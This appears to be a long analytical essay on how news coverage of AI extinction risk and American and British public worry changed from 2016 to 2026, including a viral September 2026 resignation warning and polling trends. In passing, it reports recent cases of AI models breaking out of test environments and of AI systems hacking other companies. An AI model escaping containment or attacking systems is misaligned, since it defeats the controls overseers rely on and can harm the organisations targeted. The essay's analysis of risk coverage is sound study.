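Swedish coverage followed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted articles by whether they argued about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. Articles about short-term risks, such as police using unreliable facial recognition, increased most after ChatGPT's release. Articles about long-term risks, such as AI companies playing "Russian roulette" with humanity, increased only modestly. Most articles made no core argument about risk.

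Apocalyptic language did become more common. Bleich and Star, writing in The Conversation, collected articles from three American newspapers that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" between 1980 and 2023. After they removed articles about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear weapons. We can't tell from this comparison between fears whether AI articles had become more apocalyptic or only more numerous.

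### The launch was not the only news

The six months after ChatGPT's release brought public warnings about AI as well as excitement about the chatbot. In March 2023 more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In early May newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about AI. On 30 May hundreds of executives and academics, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected run until 31 May.

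The rise in warnings may therefore be due as much to who was speaking as to what the chatbot could do. Sentences labelled as warnings became three times as common relative to other kinds, and a reporter who quotes Hinton will naturally write that he "warned". But the scientists were also reacting to the new systems. A more capable AI gives people more reason for both excitement and fear, so the two could rise together without either affecting the other. Capability hype would be the cause only if the promises led to more warnings than the systems alone would have prompted.

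The mix of news sites also changed. Only about 1 percent of Fox News's articles in the collection came from before the launch, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew about tenfold. If the sites that started covering AI late tended to be more alarmed, the overall share of alarmed coverage would rise even if no site changed how it covered AI.

A shorter period includes fewer other events that could affect coverage. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) measured the emotional tone of 14,752 American articles and compared the 30 days before and after the launches of three OpenAI systems. Overall, tone did not change significantly after ChatGPT's release.

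That result provides little evidence about the surge, because the search period ended on 30 December 2022 and online coverage of ChatGPT didn't really pick up until January and February 2023. The search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

Paluch found that coverage of AI became significantly more negative after GPT-3, an earlier language model, came out on 28 May 2020. But George Floyd had been murdered three days earlier, and within the next few weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police. These events seem a likelier cause of the gloomy articles than a program that few people outside the field had heard of, so even a 30-day window can point to the wrong event.

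Over the whole seven years, the tone of the articles became more negative while their language about the future became more positive. Both changes were tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

### How much of it concerns extinction or loss of control?

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) separates categories of AI risk that most counts combine, from faked photographs to the end of the world. The researchers used a language model to identify the harms described in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found harms in 16,312 articles. Of these, 50.6 percent dealt with what the researchers call societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 percent with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24 percent with existential risks.

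That comes to about 1,200 articles, or less than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the collection. The figures are approximate because the model sometimes misclassified harms. Still, they suggest that only a small minority of AI coverage during the largest AI boom mentioned extinction or loss of control.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, used different categories and got a much higher figure. It covered six countries over the same months and found that 20.0 percent of American articles reporting harms dealt with "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This category includes catastrophe, but also chatbots with weak safeguards. Left-leaning outlets tended to stress such weaknesses, and right-leaning ones the danger of extinction or loss of control. Both groups of articles would count equally towards a safety share, although some describe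 AI as too weak and others as too powerful.

The longest recent series comes from finance. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for any that contained both an AI term and a risk-related word. Their share of everything the newspaper published rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

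This percentage combines AI's share of the newspaper with the safety share of AI coverage, so a 25-fold increase could come entirely from the newspaper writing more about AI. The list of risk words is also broad and includes "fear", "crisis" and "instability", which often appear in business news. Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 topics, then checked 20 leading articles from each. In four topics, no more than three of the 20 were about harm from AI. When Shen matched the other 14 topics to a standard list of risks, the category for unsafe or failing AI systems received no weight. The collection included articles about human extinction, but they didn't form a recurring theme of their own.

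| Articles | What counts as danger | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 popular sites, December 2022 to May 2023 | Any danger label in a sentence about AI | 44.8% of AI articles |
| American outlets, 2022 to 2024 | Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% of articles reporting harms |
| 27 countries, 2022 to 2024 | Existential risk | 7.2% of articles reporting harms, or about 2.8% of AI articles |
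| *Wall Street Journal*, 2025 | An AI term and a risk term | 7.7% of all articles |

Nobody seems to have published yearly figures for existential risk alone as a share of AI news. Nerlich's search comes closest, but it stops in June 2023 and has no total for AI news to calculate a share from. It would also miss articles that said "extinction" or "wipe out humanity" but never "existential risk". The two studies by Allaham and colleagues give shares but pool nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether the shares rose or fell.

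One of Shen's findings counts against a simple link between coverage and product launches. The largest peaks in one group of articles, which Shen labelled misinformation, mostly came from government and policy news, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders, and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Politicians may have acted because of the boom, but the timing of the articles followed the politicians' actions.

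### The disappointment of late 2025

If fear of AI follows excitement about it, fear should have declined in the second half of 2025. In August OpenAI released GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that using the model felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that the launch was something of a letdown. It had technical bugs, and OpenAI abruptly cut off access to its older models, then reversed the decision. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but many people felt it was a step backwards in daily use. Meanwhile, companies kept spending enormous sums on data centres without knowing whether there would be enough demand, and talk of an investment bubble spread.

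*MIT Technology Review* responded with a set of articles titled "Hype Correction". According to the magazine's description on the Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction* page, the articles examined Altman's record of grand statements, explained what an AI bubble might look like, and questioned whether AI was about to replace lawyers. One long feature was about whether AI coding tools made programmers more productive.

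Two White House advisers went further and argued that the disappointment had proved the warnings wrong. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who fears an AI catastrophe.) Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

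Their argument assumes that the danger depends on AGI arriving soon. For the same package, a reporter interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and many rejected that assumption. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that even if AGI were 30 years away, a lot of people should be working on the problem now. She also pointed out that expert forecasts had shortened over the ChatGPT era, from many decades to between a few years and 20 years.

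Russell's reply holds for the basic argument. If machines more capable than people would be hard to control, a delay leaves more time to learn how to control them but doesn't make them easier to control. But the urgency of the warnings does depend on dates, and some warnings included them. "AI 2027", a widely read forecast published that April, had the year in its title. Most of the interviewees said they now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought, and one of them, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, was relieved: "Thank God we have more time." A small delay was a sensible reason to revise a timetable but not to drop the subject, and one disappointing product was weak evidence for what Krishnan called "proven".

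The interviews can't show whether public attention had faded. The reporter chose some of the biggest names in the field, people who had often spent years on the problem and were among the least likely to lose interest. The evidence conflicts on whether editors and readers lost interest.

According to Obsolete, safety advocates were "on the back foot", and talk of a bubble had overwhelmed other discussion of AI. But *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay published that December, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of claims about existential risk during the year. It names "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that came out in September, a month after GPT-5. The essay is highly critical of such claims and also describes an AI investment bubble, so its author had no obvious wish to overstate how durable the warnings were. Still, two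 prominent publications are too few to measure how much coverage there was. Publishers also schedule books many months ahead, so the September date had nothing to do with how people received GPT-5.

A slump in excitement about AI can also produce coverage of its dangers, by raising the question of whether the warnings were wrong. "Hype Correction" included an article of interviews with safety researchers, which the magazine commissioned because AI had disappointed people. A count of safety articles that month would have included it.

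AI coverage may not have shrunk, since articles about an AI bubble are also articles about AI. Coverage can become more pessimistic without becoming less frequent. In that case, the bubble stories would have added to the total and lowered the share of AI coverage about safety, even if reporters wrote as many warnings as before. The *Wall Street Journal* figure for 2025 can't settle this, because a single number for the whole year wouldn't show a dip that began in August.

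Companies' own statements of risk kept increasing. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks how many annual reports mention AI as a risk to the business:

| Year of report | Reports mentioning AI risk |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 9.8% |
| 2024 | 30.4% |
| 2025 | 41.2% |

Partial figures for 2026 suggest that the rise has continued. The big jump came in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, because companies write these reports once a year about the previous year. Most of the 2025 reports therefore probably don't reflect the mood after GPT-5. Lawyers also have little reason to delete a risk once it is listed, so this measure would fall slowly even if executives had stopped worrying. It shows that one kind of attention can outlast a news cycle, but companies' worries about their own business are very different from concern about human extinction.

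### The swing back

The disappointment soon gave way to renewed excitement. By early 2026, coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, had become noticeably better, and programmers could hand over whole tasks that they had previously done themselves with a chatbot's help. Because these tools were much stronger, the productivity question that *MIT Technology Review* had asked a few months earlier needed to be asked again.

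Anyone who took GPT-5's weakness in August as evidence against the warnings about AI's dangers should, by the same reasoning, have taken the stronger product available by the spring as evidence for them. The improvement also removed the main reason for thinking that AGI was far off.

There is good evidence that coverage of AI's dangers rises with excitement about its abilities, but nobody has shown that it falls when excitement fades. Articles about AI's dangers increased greatly during the ChatGPT surge, as did articles about AI overall, and the same seems to have happened on a smaller scale from 2016 to 2019. There was little alarmed coverage in the slump before ChatGPT, but there may not have been less than in the preceding boom. In the slump of late 2025, coverage of AI may not have fallen at all.

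It is also hard to tell what drove coverage of AI's dangers. In 2023 AI's abilities, companies' promises about them and the number of famous people raising the alarm all increased within a few months, so any of the three could explain the extra coverage. For a short time in late 2025, enthusiasm fell while test scores kept rising and scientists kept issuing warnings. Monthly counts of AI articles and danger articles from July 2025 to March 2026 would help show whether reporters were responding to the technology or to the excitement around it, but nobody appears to have published any.

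## Why did a warning about AI spread so widely in September 2026?

By March 2026 coding agents had revived excitement about AI, but alarm about it seemed to have faded. That month the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released a podcast episode called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its introduction recalled the extinction warnings of a few years earlier and added, "And then: we moved on." Less than six months later, a little-known 27-year-old researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and AI's dangers led the evening news.

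### From a resignation to the evening news

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years training AI models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted.

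That night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the odds at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

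Coxon and Hubinger made different claims that are easy to confuse. Coxon described what people in the industry think *could* happen by the end of the decade, while Hubinger gave his own odds for a period ending in 2036.

By Wednesday evening Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, put the figure at over 150 million on Thursday afternoon. Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed Coxon on Wednesday, and Anderson Cooper and MS NOW's Ari Melber also had him on their shows. Someone created a Wikipedia article about him the day after he resigned.

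Politicians responded just as quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collected the first reactions in Washington. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Ground News' *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security. But when President Trump was asked whether he had concerns about AI, he replied, "I don't have any," and within ten days of the post he had called the fears a "hoax".

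The story stayed in the news for more than two weeks. ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI's dangers on Monday 14 September, as Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters. Two weeks later CNN published Shammas's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), which opens with a mother who stopped in the street while reading the warnings on her phone. On 30 September ABC and CBS were still covering the danger in their reports on a White House AI summit, which Houck (2026) criticised in *We Are DOOMED*.

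### The warnings that didn't spread

More senior people had been issuing similar warnings for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with several of them:

| Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI in the *New York Times* | No figure |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, writing that safety has taken "a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
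| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign a letter asking for tools to slow AI development | No figure |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 150 million in two days |

View counts overstate readership because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. One person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past. Still, by the same crude measure, Coxon got about 150 times as many views as Sharma over the same length of time.

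A change in how X counts or promotes posts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, recalls a post about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", that got well over 100 million views in February, the same month as Sharma's resignation. An AI post could therefore already get that many views. That post was mainly about what AI could do, while a warning from an Anthropic safety researcher in February got about a hundredth as many views. This would fit a pattern in which excitement comes first and alarm follows some months later, but two viral posts are too few to establish one.

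### Six explanations

Commentators have offered at least six reasons why Coxon reached so many people. A good explanation also has to account for why Sharma and the July letter drew a smaller response, so it helps to check which conditions were already present then.

| Condition | Sharma, February | Letter, July | Coxon, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent incidents of AI systems hacking other companies | No | Yes | Yes |
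| Majority opposition to data centres | Just emerging | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic preparing to sell shares | Not yet filed | Filed in June | Weeks away |
| Senior staff publicly worried | Little sign of it | Yes | Yes |
| One person giving up a job | Yes | No | Yes |
| A senior employee endorsing the warning with odds of extinction | No | No | Yes |

**Stronger models.** Better models may have made Coxon's claim more believable, but they can't account for a 150-fold jump in views in seven months unless public opinion crossed some threshold. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had begun training a system significantly more powerful than any it had released. If progress like this explained how far warnings spread, each should have spread further than the one before, but Sharma's post got fewer views than Leike's, despite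 nearly two years of rapid improvement in between.

Coxon told *Wired* that the warning's spread was "basically a question of timing", pointing to recent cases of AI models breaking out of test environments. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had the exclusive, also mentioned these cases on PBS. If they helped the warning spread, people should have been paying more attention to AI before 8 September, and there is some evidence that they were. A CNN explainer listed on Ground News' *AI's confusing terms, explained* (2026) described a "deluge" of AI news over the previous few weeks.

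The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has also repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 24 percent in December 2025 to 34 percent in August 2026. Each survey had 300 respondents, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The respondents came from an online panel and may not represent the country, but it is fairly clear that attention to AI as an extinction risk was growing before Coxon resigned.

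**Anger about data centres, bills and jobs.** Lichtenberg favours the explanation that many Americans already disliked the AI industry. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought rapid construction was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices.

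This explanation fits Sharma's small audience, because he resigned just as opinion was turning. It fits the July letter less well, because opposition was already strong by then. Someone with a high electricity bill also has no particular reason to expect human extinction, though they may be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the accounts that spread Coxon's post had previously complained about data centres, but nobody seems to have done so.

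Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it from inside Anthropic. Ramkumar pointed out that Anthropic's staff could have distanced themselves from Coxon, which would have made him look like one disgruntled former employee. If Hubinger's support made the difference, views should have accelerated sharply after his reply. The published view counts can't show whether they did, because they begin on Wednesday evening, when both posts had been up for most of a day.

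The July letter also had plenty of inside support, including from Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. But its signatories made a careful policy request, asking for ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone and attached a number, which was much easier to put in a headline. The story also had a young man who had just quit and was willing to go on television.

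**Chance.** Lichtenberg suggests that small accidents, such as which accounts shared the post first, could have started an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim more believable. If chance mattered this much, nearly identical warnings should have reached audiences of very different sizes, and they did. This is a weak test, because chance could explain almost any set of audience numbers. Not everything was accidental either, since Coxon had a national newspaper lined up.

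Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people therefore read Hubinger's post as marketing, reasoning that a product dangerous enough to end the world must be powerful. Others thought it was a serious blunder. If the warning was marketing, the people spreading it should have stood to gain. Coxon did not, because he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and he urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence would also be a strange thing to advertise to investors. The sale may have helped the warning spread because business reporters were already watching Anthropic closely, which made a public resignation there bigger news than it would have been a year earlier.

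Most of the background conditions were in place by July, so they can't explain September on their own, but they probably made Coxon's audience more receptive. He most likely got more attention than the letter because he and Hubinger gave reporters a person, a sacrifice and a number to write about within a few hours of each other. The comparison is imperfect, since a letter doesn't collect views as a post does. Nobody looking at these conditions on 7 September could have said whether the next warning would get 15 million views or 150 million, so luck may have played a large part.

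### Was it a media storm?

The wave almost certainly lasted a full week, as Boydstun and her colleagues' definition of a media storm requires. French newspapers' interest in the Uber crash in Tempe had dropped by the third day, whereas American newscasts were leading with AI's dangers on the sixth day after Coxon's post. New events helped keep the story going. On 16 September BroBible, a sports and entertainment site, published Charles's *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (2026), about another researcher who had resigned with a warning. That fits Kepplinger and Habermeier's finding that one prominent event makes editors more willing to report similar ones. One article on an entertainment site is weak evidence, though, and a senior researcher's resignation might have made news anyway.

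The amount of coverage is harder to establish. The only available count comes from Ground News, which groups 819 articles under the story *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*. That count includes reposts. For example, CNN's explainer is listed as seven articles, one original and six copies. If every article had been copied as often, there would be 117 originals, but the true ratio is unknown. The definition also requires a fifth of the front page, which Ground News doesn't track.

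The required jump to two and a half times the previous week's coverage is the most doubtful part, because AI was already getting so much attention. A newspaper that had run six front-page stories about AI in the first week of September would have needed 15 the next week. Someone could settle the question in an afternoon by checking the front pages of a few newspapers from 1 to 15 September. The wave looks like a media storm, but nobody has yet shown that it meets the definition.

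### How journalists judged the coverage

Many journalists thought their own profession had handled the story badly. According to the summary of Linehan's Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". A media column that Fox News republished as *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) describes a "tidal wave" of stories by reporters who had little idea how serious the threat was. The columnist thought the volume of coverage had itself created a sense of crisis, but didn't think most outlets had joined the doomsayers. Forlini objected that Coxon left people frightened without telling them what to do.

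The technology writer Karl Bode was much harsher. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of repeating "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" without evidence while ignoring corruption, pollution and harm to workers. Coxon warned about future systems that improve themselves, and he told television interviewers that current models could not cause extinction, but Bode describes his main worry as software that is already sentient and contemplating murder. Bode also emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic, although Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, had already pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

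Bode's criticism about evidence is stronger. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay on a campaign group's website, Jones (2026) also objects that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". The PBS interview with Ramkumar partly supports this. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, asked sensible questions about the industry's motives and made clear that the danger came from much more capable future systems, but he never asked how anyone had arrived at 10 percent. Nolan gave some context by citing a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 10 percent chance on extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. The survey shows that Hubinger's estimate wasn't unusual among researchers, but it doesn't show that the estimate was correct.

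Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, argued that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but less well placed to judge whether those beliefs were true. Marcus thinks the media rarely separated the two. An interviewer could have treated Coxon's account of those beliefs as reliable testimony, which Hubinger and Marks then confirmed, and asked someone else to examine the forecast.

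Critics on the right and left disliked the coverage for different reasons. Graham (2026) called it the networks' latest panic in *BROADCAST BIAS* and compared it to their reporting on global warming. Lennard (2026) argued in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it drew attention away from data centres and military AI. Either complaint could be correct whether or not the warning was true.

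### When the shares fell

A fall in technology stocks later that autumn provided something close to a natural test of whether warnings about AI depend on financial excitement. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If the warnings do depend on financial excitement, coverage of AI's dangers should have dropped as well.

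Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety articles, a tally of front pages or an analysis of what people searched for from October to early December. Individual articles from those months show that some journalists were still writing about AI's dangers, but not whether they were writing more or less than in September.

Simply counting coverage before and after the sell-off could also mislead. Waves of news fade by themselves, so coverage in November would probably have been below its September peak even if shares had kept rising. The American midterm elections on 3 November, two days before the worst of the sell-off, also took up space that might otherwise have gone to AI. And investors were partly reacting to the backlash against AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that one of their worries was that the Democrats'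 victory would slow data centre construction. Public hostility may therefore have helped to push shares down, rather than fading as they fell.

A better test would compare the last two weeks of October with the last two weeks of November, leaving out the election and the days around the crash. It would separately count all articles about AI, articles about its dangers, and articles about AI companies' share prices. If the number of articles about dangers held steady while shares fell, that would be good evidence that this coverage doesn't depend on investors' enthusiasm. It would not show that the coverage is independent of hype about AI's capabilities, because companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the sell-off.

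## Does public worry about AI follow the news?

Public worry about AI follows the news only loosely, as far as polls can show. In spring 2026, when a podcast was asking why everyone had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse, Americans were about as worried that AI would wipe out humanity as they had been during the ChatGPT boom of 2023. Their worry had fallen in between, and it began to rise again more than a year before the alarm of September 2026.

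Few polls can show a trend. Our World in Data, a publication that charts long-run statistics, points out that most surveys about AI were run only once. The best polling over time on extinction from AI comes from YouGov, a British polling firm, which repeatedly asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

### Seven readings of one question

YouGov (2023) first asked in early April 2023, shortly after more than a thousand people had called for a pause in AI training, and found that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure fell to 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 39 percent the following March (YouGov, 2024). It reached its lowest point, 36 percent, at the end of 2024, and was still only 37 percent in March 2025. It then rose to 43 percent in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45 percent at the start of April 2026 (YouGov,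 2026).

Many of the same polls also asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. YouGov (2025) published an extra result for that question, from August 2025.

| Date | Respondents | Concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% | 42% |
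| November–December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% | 47% |
| August 2025 | 1,122 citizens | – | 45% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% | 46% |

Some of these changes are probably noise. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For the late 2024 poll, that is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110), or about 2.8 points either way.

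YouGov gives a wider margin of error, about 4 points, because it counts some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population. In the April 2026 poll, the most heavily weighted respondent counted about a hundred times as much as the least heavily weighted. With this weighting, the poll of 1,099 respondents was roughly as precise as a poll of 660 equally weighted people.

Both polls in a comparison have errors, so a change between two of the smaller polls needs to exceed about five points before it means much. The fall from 46 to 36 percent and the rise from 36 to 45 are well above that threshold. The jump between March and June 2025 is only just above it, and the smaller changes could all be due to chance.

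YouGov also changed whom it asked, from all adults in 2023 to only citizens from 2024. That probably didn't cause the fall, because a second YouGov poll in April 2023 interviewed 1,000 citizens and also got 46 percent. YouGov ran the second poll because critics thought the first had primed people to worry by telling them about fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question. The result didn't change when YouGov removed that passage, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity.

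YouGov may have drawn an unusually optimistic sample for its late 2024 poll, when worry about extinction was at its low point. Only 28 percent of workers in that poll worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, compared with 34 or 35 percent in YouGov's polls from 2023, earlier in 2024 and June 2025. The share expecting AI to harm society was also unusually low. But worry about extinction was just as low three months later, with different respondents, so the dip was probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

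The trend in these surveys is more reliable than the percentages themselves. In a YouGov survey from around March 2026, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, slightly more said the same of AI, even though AI is a technology. Similarly, in April 2023, more people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending at all (43 percent). Naming a particular cause seems to make the danger easier to picture. A quarter of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion.

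### Did worry rise and fall with coverage?

Public worry about AI tracked news coverage most clearly in 2023. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share who are more concerned at 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when AI coverage also surged.

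Britain had a similar jump. YouGov asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5 percent chose robots or AI, and in February 2022 only 7 percent did, even though American newspapers' AI coverage had boomed and declined in between. Shortly after AI executives signed their extinction statement in 2023, YouGov (2023) found that the figure had risen to 17 percent. No other cause had gained since the previous year. But Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes.

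Concern about AI in daily life then stayed at its new level, much as Anthony Downs would have predicted, while concern about extinction fell by ten points. This may be because people keep encountering AI at work and on their phones, whereas most of them hear about human extinction only in the news.

Public worry about extinction from AI fell in 2024, even though the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of AI's risks grew sharply after 2022. The most obvious explanation is that news coverage of extinction in particular may have declined, but this can't be tested without yearly counts of that coverage.

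The recovery in worry fits the news less well. It was already under way by June 2025, before the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August and the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September. "AI 2027" came out in April and could have contributed, but expectations of harm to society had started rising by March.

Fear of AI shows no visible drop during the disappointment of late 2025, though it should have dropped if it depended on excitement about AI's abilities. In the days after GPT-5's release, 45 percent expected AI to harm society, about the same as in June and the following spring. The extinction series has no reading between June 2025 and the end of March 2026, when worry was back to roughly its 2023 level, so it could have missed a brief dip.

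Other polls that spring also found pessimism about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania reported that 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, while 17 percent expected a positive one. In a March poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, 47 percent expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. By May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. The podcast may have been right about journalists, but most of the public was evidently still worried.

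### After the September alarm

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 set off weeks of heavy coverage, and pollsters rushed to measure the effect. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity. People can think this without being terrified of AI, and a single poll can't show that opinion has changed.

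The highest number came at the end of the month, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45 percent from April, because 18 percent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while hardly any of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the unsure people would raise YouGov's figure to about 54 percent, which closes a third of the gap. The wording may explain some of the rest, since a threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race. The remainder could be a real increase, but these two polls can't show how large it was.

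Quinnipiac had asked one of its other questions before, so the answers can be compared over time. In the quieter year before the warnings about extinction, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). After three weeks of the warnings, it was 53 percent.

People could easily have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about their own daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests this, as does the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the week's warnings. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI's development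 but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Worry had also become more partisan. In the September YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from about the same time, compares concern about extinction with its 2023 level. It had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

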